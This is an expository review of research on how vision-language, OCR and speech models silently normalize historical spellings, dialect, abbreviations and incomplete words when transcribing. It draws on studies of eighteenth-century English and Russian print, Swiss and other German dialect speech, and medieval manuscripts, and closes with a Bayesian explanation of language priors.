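Full transcription may not be necessary when a teacher already knows what the pupil was supposed to write, as in a dictation. *Offline Detection of Misspelled Handwritten Words by Convolving Recognition Model Features* (2023) describes a model that judges whether an image of handwriting matches the expected text. Its average precision was 19.5% better than that of the usual method, which transcribes the handwriting and then compares the two texts. The researchers left out the usual language model because, they say, a system that relies on how words should look stops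 being sensitive to mistakes.

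## How models modernize historical spelling

An old spelling usually recurs, unlike most misspellings. A careless writer may produce *becuase* once on a page, but a great many words in a Russian book from 1780 end with a letter that modern Russian leaves out after a final consonant. A model that favours modern forms therefore has far more chances to alter a historical page than a modern page with an occasional misspelling.

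### English print

To compare TrOCR with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from early 2025, Vesalainen and colleagues trained both on about 195,000 images of single lines. The target was a diplomatic transcription, which should have favoured faithful copying. About 62,000 of the lines came from colour scans of eighteenth-century books, with transcriptions corrected by hand. Another 68,000 came from a large digital library of the period's books, where a program had matched page images to existing transcriptions. The remaining 65,000 were artificial, with text in period typefaces on backgrounds from real scans.

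The test used about 10,000 lines of English print from the early eighteenth century onward, none of them from a book in the training set. Qwen's character error rate was 0.60% and TrOCR's was 1.05%. The gap was wider on black-and-white scans, where the rates were 0.77% and 1.46%.

But Qwen also changed *Antient history* to *Ancient history* and *imploy their thoughts* to *employ their thoughts*. TrOCR's changes were mostly limited to splitting ligatures (joined letters such as *æ*), as in *Caesar* for *Cæsar*, which Qwen also did.

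Vesalainen and colleagues report that Qwen and the other model normalized at similar overall rates once changes to long *s* were accounted for, and differed only in the kinds of changes they made. They don't print the rates, so the evidence for that difference is a handful of examples. They list three lexical changes (changes to a word's spelling) by Qwen. One of them, *phænomena* to *phaenomena*, doesn't belong there, because the modern spelling is *phenomena* and Qwen only split the ligature, as both models did in *Cæsar*. The change from *antient* to *ancient* could be a misreading, since a worn *t* looks much like a *c*. The best example is *imploy* to *employ*, because few readers would mistake an *i* for an *e*.

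Qwen changed *imploy* even after training on many lines of faithful transcription. That training left its image encoder unchanged and adjusted only a small part of the model, so the patterns of English Qwen had learned earlier evidently survived.

Those expectations sometimes led Qwen to replace words as well as modernize spelling. It wrote *merely enforced* for *rigorously enforced* and *Gentleman of the Britains* for *Groans of the Britains*. TrOCR's mistakes were often easier to spot, such as *Celteze* for *Celtæ*, which any proofreader would query. Few would query *Ancient*, and a spellchecker with an eighteenth-century word list wouldn't flag it either, because printers of the time also used that spelling.

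Vesalainen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's lower error rate may be worth the risk of silent normalization, even for demanding editorial work, if editors understand and monitor that risk. That seems right for a search index, but error rates understate the risk for a study of spelling, because modernizations all shift the spelling in the same direction. If a linguist counted *Antient* and *Ancient* decade by decade, TrOCR's garbled words would add noise, but Qwen's changes would turn some instances of *Antient* into *Ancient* and make the new form seem to have spread earlier than it did.

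### Two reforms of the Russian alphabet

Russia's two alphabet reforms make it easier to see whether a model errs toward older or newer spelling. Until 1708 printers used the Church Slavonic script, with about 45 letters and many accents. Between 1708 and 1710 Peter the Great introduced the Civil font, a typeface for secular books with 38 characters. The reform of 1918 abolished four more letters and dropped the hard sign, ъ, from the ends of words. For a while, spelling also indicated a publisher's politics, because émigrés who opposed the Bolsheviks kept printing the old letters.

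A model modernizes an eighteenth-century Russian book when it replaces an old letter with the one used since the 1918 spelling reform. The opposite mistake, *over-historicization*, is inserting letters or forms older than the document, such as a letter that Peter the Great had removed.

Levchenko took her test pages from 428 books from about 1750 to 1800, in a restricted collection at the National Library of Russia. She chose books that nobody had transcribed online, so that the models couldn't have memorized the text. In every prompt, she asked for the original orthography. She described the study in two 2025 papers, which give slightly different counts. One lists 1,029 pages and 12 models, while *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* lists 1,030 pages and 11 models. All the models in her results tables date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

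The table shows what happened to three letters that belong in these books and one that doesn't. The percentages come from the second paper.

| Letter | In books of 1750–1800 | In modern Russian | Highest share a model kept | Common wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ѣ (yat) | In use, as in *повѣсть* ("tale") | Replaced by *е* in 1918 | 91.7% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | *е*, *ъ*, or nothing |
| ъ (hard sign) | Common at the end of words, as in *столъ* ("table") | Survives only inside words | 93.1% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | *ь*, capital *Ъ*, or nothing |
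| ї (*i* with two dots) | In use, but giving way to *і* | Neither form survives; the letter is now *и* | 30.3% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | *і* |
| ѧ (little yus) | Gone since Peter's reform | Replaced by *я* | Does not apply | Inserted in place of *я* |

### How many old letters the models kept

Besides the overall CER, Levchenko scored the letters specific to the period by themselves:

| Model | CER | Error rate on period letters |
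|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.36% | 9.83% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 6.14% | 32.00% |
| Claude-3.5 | 6.79% | 15.24% |

Gemini-2.0 had a slightly lower overall character error rate than Claude-3.5, but its error rate on letters specific to the period was more than twice as high. Choosing between them by overall error rate would therefore have meant using the worse model for a diplomatic edition.

But not all of these errors are modernizations. OpenAI's models replaced ѣ with the modern *е* more often than any other company's, but did so for only 2.3% to 6.1% of yats. The Claude models kept 82% to 86% of yats, so most of the rest must have become something other than *е*. For instance, they sometimes wrote a capital *Ѣ*.

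Capitals explain an even larger part of the results for the hard sign. Claude-3.5 and Claude-3.7 kept only 68% to 73% of hard signs, but more than half of the rest came out as a capital *Ъ*. Printers of the time often set the letter slightly above the line, and Levchenko thinks the models read the raised letter as a capital. These capitals are errors, but they don't modernize the spelling.

The two papers report different preservation rates for yat, so small differences between models deserve little weight. In the other paper, Levchenko gives rates from 77.30% for Claude-3.5 to 89.03% for Gemini-2.0. Claude-3.5's rate is below the conference paper's range for the Claude models, and Gemini-2.0's is below the 91.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

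### Two dots or one

The models kept the letter ї far less often than the other two. It appears about eight times per document in books from the 1750s to the 1770s. Printers gradually replaced it with *і*, which has one dot, without any decree requiring the change. Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 30.3% of these letters, while Qwen-2.5-VL and o4-mini each kept 2.1%. In 60% to 84% of cases, the models wrote *і* instead.

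Levchenko argues that the models detect ї and treat it as a mistake. They substitute another letter instead of leaving a gap, and she takes this to mean that they recognized the letter's position and structure. On this view, the losses of ї are corrections, like changing *imploy* to *employ*.

The substitutions don't establish this, since a model that missed the second dot would also write *і*. The two letters differ by one small mark, and Levchenko accepted scans as low as 150 pixels per inch, where a printed dot may be only a couple of pixels wide. Her other paper lists two forms of *i* among pairs of letters that are easy to confuse by eye.

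Her results also contain many letter confusions that no language prior would suggest. In the Civil font, *т* can look much like *ш*, and several models wrote *ш* for *т* even where the rest of the word ruled it out. If those models misread a whole letter in such cases, they could easily misread a dot.

It is also hard to call the change a modernization, because the 1918 reform removed the letter *і* from Russian and the same word today has *и*. A model that enforced present-day spelling would have written *и*, but the models usually didn't.

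The language prior could still lead a model to correct toward Tolstoy's spelling rather than today's. Printers used *і* throughout the nineteenth century, so a model may have seen many more old-spelling texts with *і* than with *ї*, and it may expect *і* wherever the spelling looks old.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with the existing data. If the models can't resolve the second dot, *ї* should survive better in sharp scans than in coarse ones, and the models should sometimes make the opposite mistake, writing *ї* where a late-century printer had set *і*. If the models are biased toward *і*, almost all the errors should replace *ї* with *і*, even in good scans. Levchenko reports only the errors that replace *ї* with *і*.

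She goes further and says that the models cannot preserve a letter they never learned existed. But ї is an ordinary letter of modern Ukrainian, so it appears many times in any large model's training data, though perhaps seldom in Russian words. Her claim is also hard to reconcile with the 30.3% that Gemini-2.5-Flash kept.

GPT-4.1 made an unusual variant of this error in 19.5% of cases, replacing ї with the Latin *i*, which looks the same as the Cyrillic *і* but is a different character. A reader wouldn't notice, but a search for the Russian word would miss it.

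### Letters older than the book

Some models also wrote letters that Peter's reform had removed decades before the books were printed. GPT-4o replaced the *я* in *десяти* ("ten") with an obsolete letter. The models typically wrote little yus in place of *я* in the endings of reflexive verbs, where a medieval scribe might have put it, and they used the old letter omega in prepositions and prefixes. They had evidently learned something about medieval spelling but applied it to books printed after the reform. Levchenko adds that faded or bleeding ink may have encouraged some of the added accents.

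Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 1.06 archaic insertions per document, o4-mini 0.40 and GPT-4.1 0.32. The four other models in the count (Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen-2.5-VL, Claude-3.5 and Claude-3.7) averaged 0.03 or less, and Claude-3.7 made none. That may not hold for later versions of Claude, since one of Levchenko's examples comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which isn't in any of her tables.

Levchenko's two papers differ on which models insert archaic letters most. The conference paper calls Gemini-2.5-Flash the most aggressive but leaves GPT-4o out of the count. In the other, Levchenko says the problem is most prominent in OpenAI's models, and that GPT-4o inserted archaic letters in 59% of files. Both statements could be true. If 59% of GPT-4o's files had at least one insertion, it averaged at least 0.59 insertions per file, which is higher than the average for either of the other OpenAI models and could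 be higher than Gemini-2.5-Flash's.

The papers also disagree about the main direction of error. One says that models add obsolete letters instead of modernizing, while the conference paper calls modernization the most pervasive pattern and the added archaic letters a paradox. The counts support the conference paper only if changing ї to *і* is a modernization. In a typical document from before 1780, even the best model lost five or six of the eight ї, many more letters than any model in the count inserted. If ї is excluded, the main direction of error depends on how many yats and hard signs an average page contains, which neither paper reports.

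The prompts may have contributed to the archaic letters. The basic ones asked models to preserve the "Old Russian orthography", and specialists generally use "Old Russian" for the medieval language, so a literal reading could lead to medieval letters. Levchenko also tried a Russian prompt that described the Civil font and its period. It produced fewer insertions on average, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

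### Modernized editions as training data

Levchenko traces modernization to the models' training data. After 1918, publishers reprinted Russia's older literature in the new spelling, and digital libraries copied those editions. People who read Pushkin or Tolstoy online today nearly always read a respelled text. A language prior learned from such texts would favour the modern *повесть* over the older *повѣсть*.

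This is a reasonable explanation for the yats that became *е*, but Levchenko couldn't check it directly because she used commercial models through their public interfaces and had no access to the training texts. She acknowledges that the causal link is partly an inference.

Better evidence comes from smaller systems whose builders know what they trained on. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Systems that learned to produce normalized text directly from images of manuscripts tend to normalize too much and to invent text, and they adapt badly to new kinds of document. Systems trained on transcriptions closer to what is written on the page adapt better. One model in the review, trained to transcribe names on birth certificates and normalize middle names at the same time,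 sometimes supplied a middle name for a person who didn't have one.

This supports the central step in Levchenko's argument, that a model applies the conventions of its training texts to pages that follow different ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because the builders of those systems wanted normalized output, while nobody asked Gemini or Claude to modernize.

The Uruguayan study, *When Low CER is Not Enough*, supports the same conclusion, although its documents are typescripts from 1973 to 1985 and their odd spellings are mistakes. One of the systems, Surya, made fewer corrections to the Spanish than the other VLMs did, but it often produced an English word when the original was hard to read. The researchers suspect that Surya has a stronger prior for English than for Spanish, which would explain both patterns.

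Modernized editions can't be the whole explanation, because the models also produced many old letters correctly. Gemini-2.5-Pro could not have kept over 90% of yats and hard signs if it had learned only the modern alphabet, and GPT-4o must have learned little yus somewhere. Levchenko suggests that training data mixes medieval, eighteenth-century and modern Russian without labelling the period, so that any rare letter becomes a sign of "old text" in general. This hypothesis fits the archaic insertions well.

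In the conference paper she makes the stronger claim that models cannot learn which letters belong to which period without dates attached to their training texts. Her own counts make this doubtful. Claude-3.7 inserted no archaic letters, and Gemini-2.5-Pro inserted one in about fifty documents while keeping most of the letters that belonged there. Perhaps their developers did attach dates to the training texts, but nothing in her evidence suggests it. Models evidently can learn a good deal about which letters belong to which period, and by 2025 some had learned more than others.

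### Newer models on English handwriting

Newer models are much more accurate on older English manuscripts, which leaves fewer modernizations to find. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, a November 2025 post in the historian's newsletter Generative History, describes a test of Gemini 3 Pro on 50 handwritten documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in total, with instructions to retain spelling errors. The word error rate was 4.42%, or 1.33% excluding differences in punctuation, capitalization and other ambiguous features.

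In 61% of the remaining errors, the model replaced what was on the page with something statistically more probable. Many of these errors involved capitals or punctuation, but some involved spelling. The post also says that Gemini 3 Pro leaves old spellings and capitals uncorrected 99% of the time. It doesn't count the old spellings in the documents, and the figure is suspiciously close to the share of *all* words that the model got right under the lenient scoring, 98.7%. Most words in an English letter of 1800 have the same spelling today, so a model could get 99% of words right and still modernize a large share of the old forms.

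Changing a spelling can also change the meaning. In American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), an editor of the letters of Presidents Taylor and Fillmore describes trying Gemini 3 Pro on documents from the edition. He was impressed overall, but the model turned *Vetos* into *Votes* in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. This replaced an old spelling of *vetoes* with a common word, but the model could equally have misread the handwriting. The editor did not count errors.

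A later test shows how many modernizations several current models share. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of the same documents with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. At least one of the other models disagreed with it on 106 of these, but all three gave the same wrong reading for the remaining 33.

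About a third of those 33 were modernized or corrected spellings. For example, all three models wrote *Moose* where one writer had put *Mooss*. The rate is low, at around eleven words in 10,000, but it's a minimum for Gemini 3 Pro because the post doesn't say how many of the model's other 106 errors were modernizations.

Agreement between Gemini and Claude is weaker evidence of a correct reading for old spellings than for other words, because both models have learned largely the same modern English. An editor might still trust it, since the models come from different companies and usually make different mistakes in handwriting. In a reply to a reader, Generative History describes the 33 shared errors as mostly modernizations and abbreviations, and reports that adding a fourth model, GPT-5.5, exposed 15 of them. Adding that model also roughly doubled the number of words that a person had to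 check.

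## Dialect, abbreviations and incomplete words

Dialect words, abbreviations and incomplete words differ from misspellings, which are slips, and from old spellings, which modern forms have replaced. A dialect form is correct in its own variety. An abbreviation such as *Jno.* for *John* is a convention the writer expected readers to know. An incomplete word may be all that the page shows. A model that replaces any of these with a full standard word corrects something that wasn't wrong, and sometimes several standard words would fit equally well.

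### Dialect in writing

Some dialect forms carry meaning that the nearest standard form lacks. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists several from African American English. "They be waking up too early" means this happens regularly, and "They been left" means they left a long time ago. Speakers can also omit *is*, as in "She tall". *VALUE* (2022), which converts standard English test sentences into African American English by rule, notes that the verb has to stay in some contexts, such as imperatives.

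A transcription that changes *They be waking up* to *They are waking up* turns a habit into something happening now. Changing *They been left* to *They have been left* is worse, because the new sentence means that somebody abandoned them. Each change affects only a word or two, but it alters what Greg calls a substantive, a reading that affects meaning.

There seem to be no direct tests of how VLMs transcribe written dialect, such as letters or folk-tale records. The closest evidence comes from *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025), which describes a system that applies 14 replacement rules to a dialect text and then has a language model finish standardizing it. Unless instructed otherwise, the models also made the text too formal, apparently because they treated dialect as a sign of informality. They even replaced words that the dialect and the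 standard language share. This suggests that if a model standardized a dialect letter while transcribing it, it might also change words that aren't dialect, but it doesn't show that a model asked only to transcribe the letter would standardize it.

### Dialect in speech

The evidence from speech recognition is better, although the input is of a different kind. About 5.5 million people speak Swiss German, a group of dialects with no standard spelling, and they mostly write in Standard German. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) therefore treats transcribing Swiss German as translation. Most developers of Swiss German systems have taken the same view and trained on recordings paired with Standard German text.

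Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, produces Standard German from Swiss German speech without extra training for the task. Dolev and colleagues tested its 2023 large-v3 version against Standard German references. Its word error rate was 23.0% on a large collection of read sentences and 29.5% on speeches from the Bernese parliament. Systems that other researchers had trained for the task reached 14.0% and 23.7% on the same collections.

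The scoring marked some of Whisper's correct output as wrong. A speaker in parliament said in Swiss German *und das isch schlächt* ("and that is bad"), and Whisper wrote *Und das ist schlecht*. The official minutes had left out the *und*, so one word in three counted as an error. In other places Whisper changed more than it needed to. It replaced *Sache* ("things") with *Dinge*, although Standard German has *Sachen*, and within one passage it switched between two past tenses where Swiss German has only one. In a separate test on mock clinical interviews, 4 of 16 transcripts contained a sentence that nobody had spoken.

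Whisper may have learned to write Swiss German as Standard German from its training data, without anyone intending it. OpenAI doesn't list Swiss German among the training languages, but Dolev and colleagues think the model probably encountered some anyway. If so, the accompanying text may well have been subtitles, which in Switzerland are in Standard German. Whisper would then have learned from the same kind of examples as the purpose-built systems.

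*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how far transcription models shift dialect toward the standard language. It used about four hours of children's stories, read by professional speakers in Franconian, Bavarian and Swabian dialects for a public broadcaster. A transcriber wrote each sentence twice, once in Standard German and once in an improvised spelling of the dialect. The two versions differed by 24% of characters on average. The researchers could then test which version a system's output resembled more.

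Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German. The output of XLS-R, an older kind of speech model, was closer to the dialect. Its larger version had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect spelling and 33% against the standard. Both models were trained on standard German speech and, as far as the researchers know, not on these dialects. But Whisper produces text with a decoder that works like a language model, whereas XLS-R has no such decoder and assigns characters to short stretches of sound.

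XLS-R is still not accurate enough for a dialect archive. The Standard German and dialect references differed by 24%, so a perfect Standard German transcript would have been slightly closer to the dialect spelling than XLS-R's output was.

Whisper also standardized some features of dialect much more than others. Blaschke and colleagues checked its output word by word on seven stories. Where dialect and standard differed only in sound or word endings, Whisper wrote the standard word 75% of the time, for example *euch* ("you") for *eich*. It changed grammar less often. These dialects put an article before a person's name, and Whisper dropped it to match the standard in only 10% of cases. It wrote *der Mathilda ihr Geldstück* ("the Mathilda her coin") where the Standard German reference had *Mathildas Geldstück*. It got most words peculiar to the dialect wrong. A linguist could learn something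 about dialect grammar from such transcripts but very little about pronunciation.

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compares how people and speech recognition systems transcribe African American English. It distinguishes changes to grammar from writing out reduced forms (*going to* for *gonna*) and from tidying hesitations. Changing the dialect's grammar makes a transcript look more standard and may misrepresent what the person said. But the paper notes that people speaking in an interview or a trial might prefer to have their reduced forms written out. Such a preference is a reason to normalize, though it would be better to ask the speakers than to leave the decision to software.

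### Abbreviations

An editor can keep *Jno.* or expand it to *John*, and a digital edition can include both. *Jno.* is an easy case because the abbreviation is well established, though someone who doesn't know it might guess *Jonathan*.

Medieval abbreviations are harder. *Handling Heavily Abbreviated Manuscripts* (Camps, Vidal-Gorène and Vernet, 2021) describes how one abbreviation can have several expansions and one word can be abbreviated in several ways. In Latin, a sign shaped like a 9 can stand for the word *cum* ("with") or for the prefix *com-* or *con-*. An *i* with a mark over it can mean *ita*, *illa*, *infra*, *prima* or *una*, so expanding it requires interpreting the passage.

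Some abbreviations should stay as they are because the context doesn't show what they stand for. Clérice and colleagues note that in a medical text, the *G.* of *G. dixit* ("G. said") reliably means Galen. But in a charter, the *S.* of *S. Parisiensis* could be Stephanus, Severinus or someone else, so they would leave it alone. Their own model, however, expanded *Io.* to *Johannis* without evidence for the name. The expansion also added a grammatical case, since *Johannis* means "of John".

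Camps and colleagues tested whether handwriting recognition works better when it learns to copy abbreviations or to expand them. They transcribed 1,861 lines by one scribe from a thirteenth-century Paris manuscript, in which about 47% of words contain an abbreviation. They made one version that kept the abbreviations and one that expanded them, and trained two recognizers on each. One recognizer works character by character. The other adds a step that recognizes whole words, and the researchers gave it a list of every abbreviation in the manuscript. The table shows their character error rates on 169 test lines.

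| Recognizer | Trained and scored on abbreviated text | Trained and scored on expanded text |
|---|---|---|
| Character-based | 4.89% | 10.59% |
| Word-based | 5.57% | 3.76% |

Error rates can be compared fairly within each column but not strictly between the two, because expanded text is longer and the same number of errors gives a lower rate. The recognizers copied abbreviations about equally well, but the character-based one made nearly three times as many errors when expanding them. The word-based one made errors mainly on very short abbreviations and on long words that were rare in the training lines, such as *misericordia* ("mercy"), which occurred once.

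Copying the abbreviations first and expanding them afterwards worked about as well as expanding them directly. On a full page, the best two-stage system had a word error rate of 31.8%, compared with 34.0% for the best direct system, but the direct system had a lower character error rate. These differences are small and come from a single scribe's work, so they don't settle which method is more accurate. The two-stage system does, however, keep a copy of the abbreviated text, which an editor can use to check each expansion.

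*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Latin court records from 1272 to 1461, in which scribes shortened about half of the words. The researchers gave the model 20 cases and told it to expand every abbreviation without brackets. In nine cases it invented text that appears nowhere in the manuscript, and in two it returned nothing. Its word error rates on the other nine ranged from 20% to 94%. The researchers ran the test in December 2025, and the models they tried from other companies at the time did worse.

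These expansions were requested, so in that sense they were not silent corrections. The prompt also told Gemini to make its best guess instead of marking doubt, which encourages some invention. But Gemini also produced whole lines with no basis in the manuscript, which goes well beyond guessing at an abbreviation.

Zhang and colleagues got better results from a small recognizer trained on about 3,600 lines of expanded text. Its word error rate was 17.8%, which fell to 11.9% when Gemini 3 Pro corrected the transcription without seeing the image. But the corrections made some of the remaining errors harder to find. In four lines that the researchers examined closely, the recognizer had made ten errors, nine of them either obvious misspellings or gibberish, such as *tonmunti* for *commune*. After Gemini's corrections, only four errors remained, but three of them would mislead a reader. Gemini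 had dropped *totius* and changed *ea*, which the scribe wrote clearly and the recognizer had read correctly, to *eam*. The researchers advise against using the corrected text without the uncorrected one beside it.

There is little documentation of how often current VLMs expand abbreviations unasked. Generative History notes that modernizations and abbreviations made up most of the errors shared by Gemini and Claude, which hints that the models do this, but it doesn't give a rate.

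### Training data with two policies

A model can learn from examples either to keep abbreviations or to expand them. This is harder when the examples are inconsistent, as happens when developers combine transcriptions from many editors.

Suppose a training set contains 100 clear instances of *Jno.*, and the transcribers kept 60 and wrote *John* for the other 40. Training penalizes the model according to how little probability it gave to the transcription in front of it. If *p* is the probability it assigns to *Jno.*, and nothing else on the page distinguishes the two groups, the average penalty is

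−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. The model learns how often editors made each choice, and no rule for making it. If it always outputs the likelier form, it will keep *Jno.* every time.

In practice, other features of the page do distinguish the groups. If the editors who expanded abbreviations worked mostly on court records and those who kept them mostly on private letters, the model will learn to expand abbreviations on pages that look like court records. Given a new archive, it may keep *Jno.* on one page and write *John* on the next because the handwriting or the layout changed.

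Clérice and colleagues wanted a model that would expand abbreviations in Old French and Latin but leave medieval spelling alone. To get enough training examples, they matched machine transcriptions of manuscripts with published editions of the same works, which gave them 4.66 million pairs of passages. But many editors had also changed the spelling or had followed a different manuscript. In a typical Old French passage, about half of the words differed without any abbreviation mark to explain it. In Latin, about a fifth did. Some of the differences were recognition errors, which the researchers couldn't separate from the respellings.

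The model learned to change spellings as well as expand abbreviations. It replaced the regional Old French form *deurs* with the more common *dors*, so the problem also affects written dialect. In Latin it mixed conventions in a way that an editor would be unlikely to choose. It preferred classical spellings such as *ph* for the medieval *f*, yet kept the medieval *-e* at the end of words where classical Latin has *-ae*.

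Developers can reduce the problem by screening their training sources. Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (*CHURRO*, 2025) built a training set of 99,491 historical pages from 155 collections, some diplomatic and others modernized. Where a collection had both the original and the expanded form of an abbreviation, they kept the original, and they excluded heavily modernized collections. A collection whose editor silently expanded abbreviations but kept the old spelling could still be mistaken for a diplomatic one.

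### Words that are divided, cut off or unfinished

Joining a word divided across two lines adds no letters, so it is usually safe in a reading text. But older English often spelled *today* as *to-day*, and if the printer divided the word after *to-*, nobody can tell from that line whether the hyphen belongs to the spelling or only to the line break. Medieval scribes often divided words without any mark. Clérice and colleagues cite earlier work in which handwriting models trained on normalized text had serious difficulty with words divided this way.

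A model that receives a whole page may join the halves of a word split across two lines, even without instructions to do so. Vesalainen and colleagues gave their models single lines partly to prevent this, since a critical edition may need to record where the lines ended. As a result, many lines end in a fragment, and the model doesn't have the rest of the word.

When a tear, a tight binding or a badly framed photograph cuts a word off, the writer did write the missing letters, but the image doesn't show what they were. Context may leave only one possible word. If a letter closes with *your obedient serv* at a torn edge, the word was surely *servant*. But the writer may have used the common abbreviation *servt*, so a transcription that supplies *ant* without marking it presents a guess as the writer's spelling. Names are much riskier to complete, because a wrong guess puts a different person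 in the record. *Robin* at the edge of a list could be complete, or it could be the start of *Robins* or *Robinson*.

A word the writer left unfinished has no missing letters to recover. Someone who wrote *I rem* and stopped may have been about to write *remember*, *remain* or *remark*, and may have stopped because none of them was right. An editor can suggest a completion in a note, but completing the word in the text misreports what the person wrote. The same problem arises in speech transcripts when a speaker breaks off and starts again. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* treats the difference between "you-" and "you" as one that doesn't change the content of speech. That is reasonable for most transcripts, but a researcher who studies hesitation needs a transcript that keeps the unfinished word.

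There is little evidence on how current VLMs treat incomplete words. The closest evidence concerns illegible text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* tested VLMs on Uruguayan typescripts with a prompt that told them to preserve abbreviations and hyphenation, not to invent missing text, and to mark unreadable passages. In one badly degraded region with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs shown still produced plausible words. Different models produced different words, which suggests that the words came from their language priors and not from faint traces on the page. VLMs also added names to perfectly legible lists, so they seem particularly likely to invent the rest of a name cut off at the margin.

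*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) provides a second piece of indirect evidence. It tested five open VLMs and two traditional OCR systems on clean images of altered Ancient Greek and Arabic text. Changing the order of the words produced a typical rise in character error rate of at most 1.65 points for any system. Altering the characters inside words produced a typical rise of 11 to 42 points for the VLMs and 3 to 6 points for traditional OCR. A fragment such as *rem* is a milder case of an unfamiliar word, so it may be misread even in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

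The researchers caution that the VLMs may have been repairing the altered words or may have had trouble reading unfamiliar letter sequences. An editor would have to check the image to tell which had happened to a fragment. A repaired *rem* would appear in the transcription as an ordinary word like *remember*, while a misread one might appear as a visible error like *rern*.

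## How a model comes to write the expected word

Suppose a book of 1730 has the word *antient*, which the Qwen model trained by Vesalainen and colleagues changed to *ancient*. A system choosing between the two spellings has the shapes on the page to go by, and also what it has learned about how English is usually written. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how to combine them:

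P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

The left side, P(text | image), is the probability of a candidate text given the image. P(image | text) is how likely a page with that text would be to look like this one. P(text) is the language prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The omitted constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

### An example with invented numbers

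Suppose the first *t* of *antient* is slightly worn but still looks much more like a *t* than a *c*, so the image favours *antient* by 20 to 1. The system learned mostly from modern text, and its prior favours *ancient* by 500 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 500/20, or 25 to 1, in favour of *ancient*, so the system writes *ancient* despite the evidence of the image.

*Antient* is much less surprising when the lines above contain *publick*, *chuse* and *shew*. If these old spellings cut the prior to 5 to 1 against *antient*, the odds become 20 × 1/5, or 4 to 1 in its favor. The table adds a case in which the letter is also blurred.

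| Situation (all numbers invented) | Image favours *antient* by | Prior favours *ancient* by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern-looking context | 20 to 1 | 500 to 1 | *ancient*, 25 to 1 |
| Old spellings nearby | 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 | *antient*, 4 to 1 |
| Old spellings nearby, blurred letter | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 | *ancient*, 2.5 to 1 |

The model is working normally in the first row, but its prior is wrong for the document because it reflects the spelling of a different period. If *ancient* really were 500 times as common in books like this one, writing it would usually be right.

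The odds of correction differ from word to word and line to line, so a model can correct one spelling on a page and keep the next without following any policy. It could even write both *antient* and *ancient* for the same spelling on one page. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, despite a prompt to preserve spelling, Qwen 3.6 changed *avejas* to *abejas* ("bees") but kept *permamentes*, a misspelling of *permanentes*. Letter shapes would suggest the opposite result, since *m* is easier to mistake for *n* than *v* is for *b*. On this account, either the prior favoured *abejas* far more strongly than *permanentes* or the two scans differed in quality. The examples don't show which, and the account can explain almost any pattern after the fact unless somebody measures the prior and the visual evidence separately.

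### How far nearby words shift the prior

In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) measured how much the spelling of one word can change the expected spelling of another. They gave T5, a text-only language model with about 770 million parameters, a list of words that included a British or American spelling such as *flavour*. They compared the probabilities of the two spellings of a second word, such as *harbour* and *harbor*.

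After an American spelling, T5 gave the American form of the next word a probability of 0.86 and the British form 0.14. After a British spelling, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.61. The odds shifted nearly tenfold, from about 6 to 1 for the American form to about 1.6 to 1 for the British one. With ten neutral words between the first spelling and the predicted word, they shifted about fivefold.

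In the invented example, *antient* becomes the more probable reading once the prior shifts by more than 25-fold. A single word produced a smaller shift than that in T5, but a page of old print contains many such words. The effect in T5 did not extend reliably to made-up words with British or American endings, so T5 seems to have learned which familiar spellings go together more than a general rule about spelling. If current models work the same way, nearby old spellings would help preserve *antient*, which printers used often, but would help less with a soldier's one-off misspelling.

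A VLM's context also includes the words it has already written. If it writes *public* for *publick* in the second line, the modern form becomes part of the context for the third. Early modernizations should therefore make later ones more likely. Researchers could test this by having a model transcribe the same line after a modernized opening and after a faithful one.

### One network instead of two factors

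Some older OCR systems calculated the two parts of the rule separately. *Lexically Aware Semi-Supervised Learning for OCR Post-Correction* (2021) describes one of them, Ocular, which has a model of the document's font and a separate language model that predicts each character from the few before it. The developer can train the language model on text from the same period as the document.

A VLM is a single network with no such parts. Its developers train it to output P(text | image) directly, and later training, including training for helpfulness, adjusts the same network. The model never calculates the 20 or the 500. Bayes' rule gives the conclusion an ideal reader with a given prior would reach, but a VLM may give the prior more or less weight than that reader would.

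Researchers can still estimate what the image contributes by running the model twice, once with the image and once without it. Karamolegkou and colleagues call the difference the *image gain*. For each token *t* that a model wrote, they calculated

gain(*t*) = log P(*t* | image, prompt) − log P(*t* | prompt)

with the model's own earlier output supplied in both runs. If the gain is near zero, the model would have written the token almost as readily without the page.

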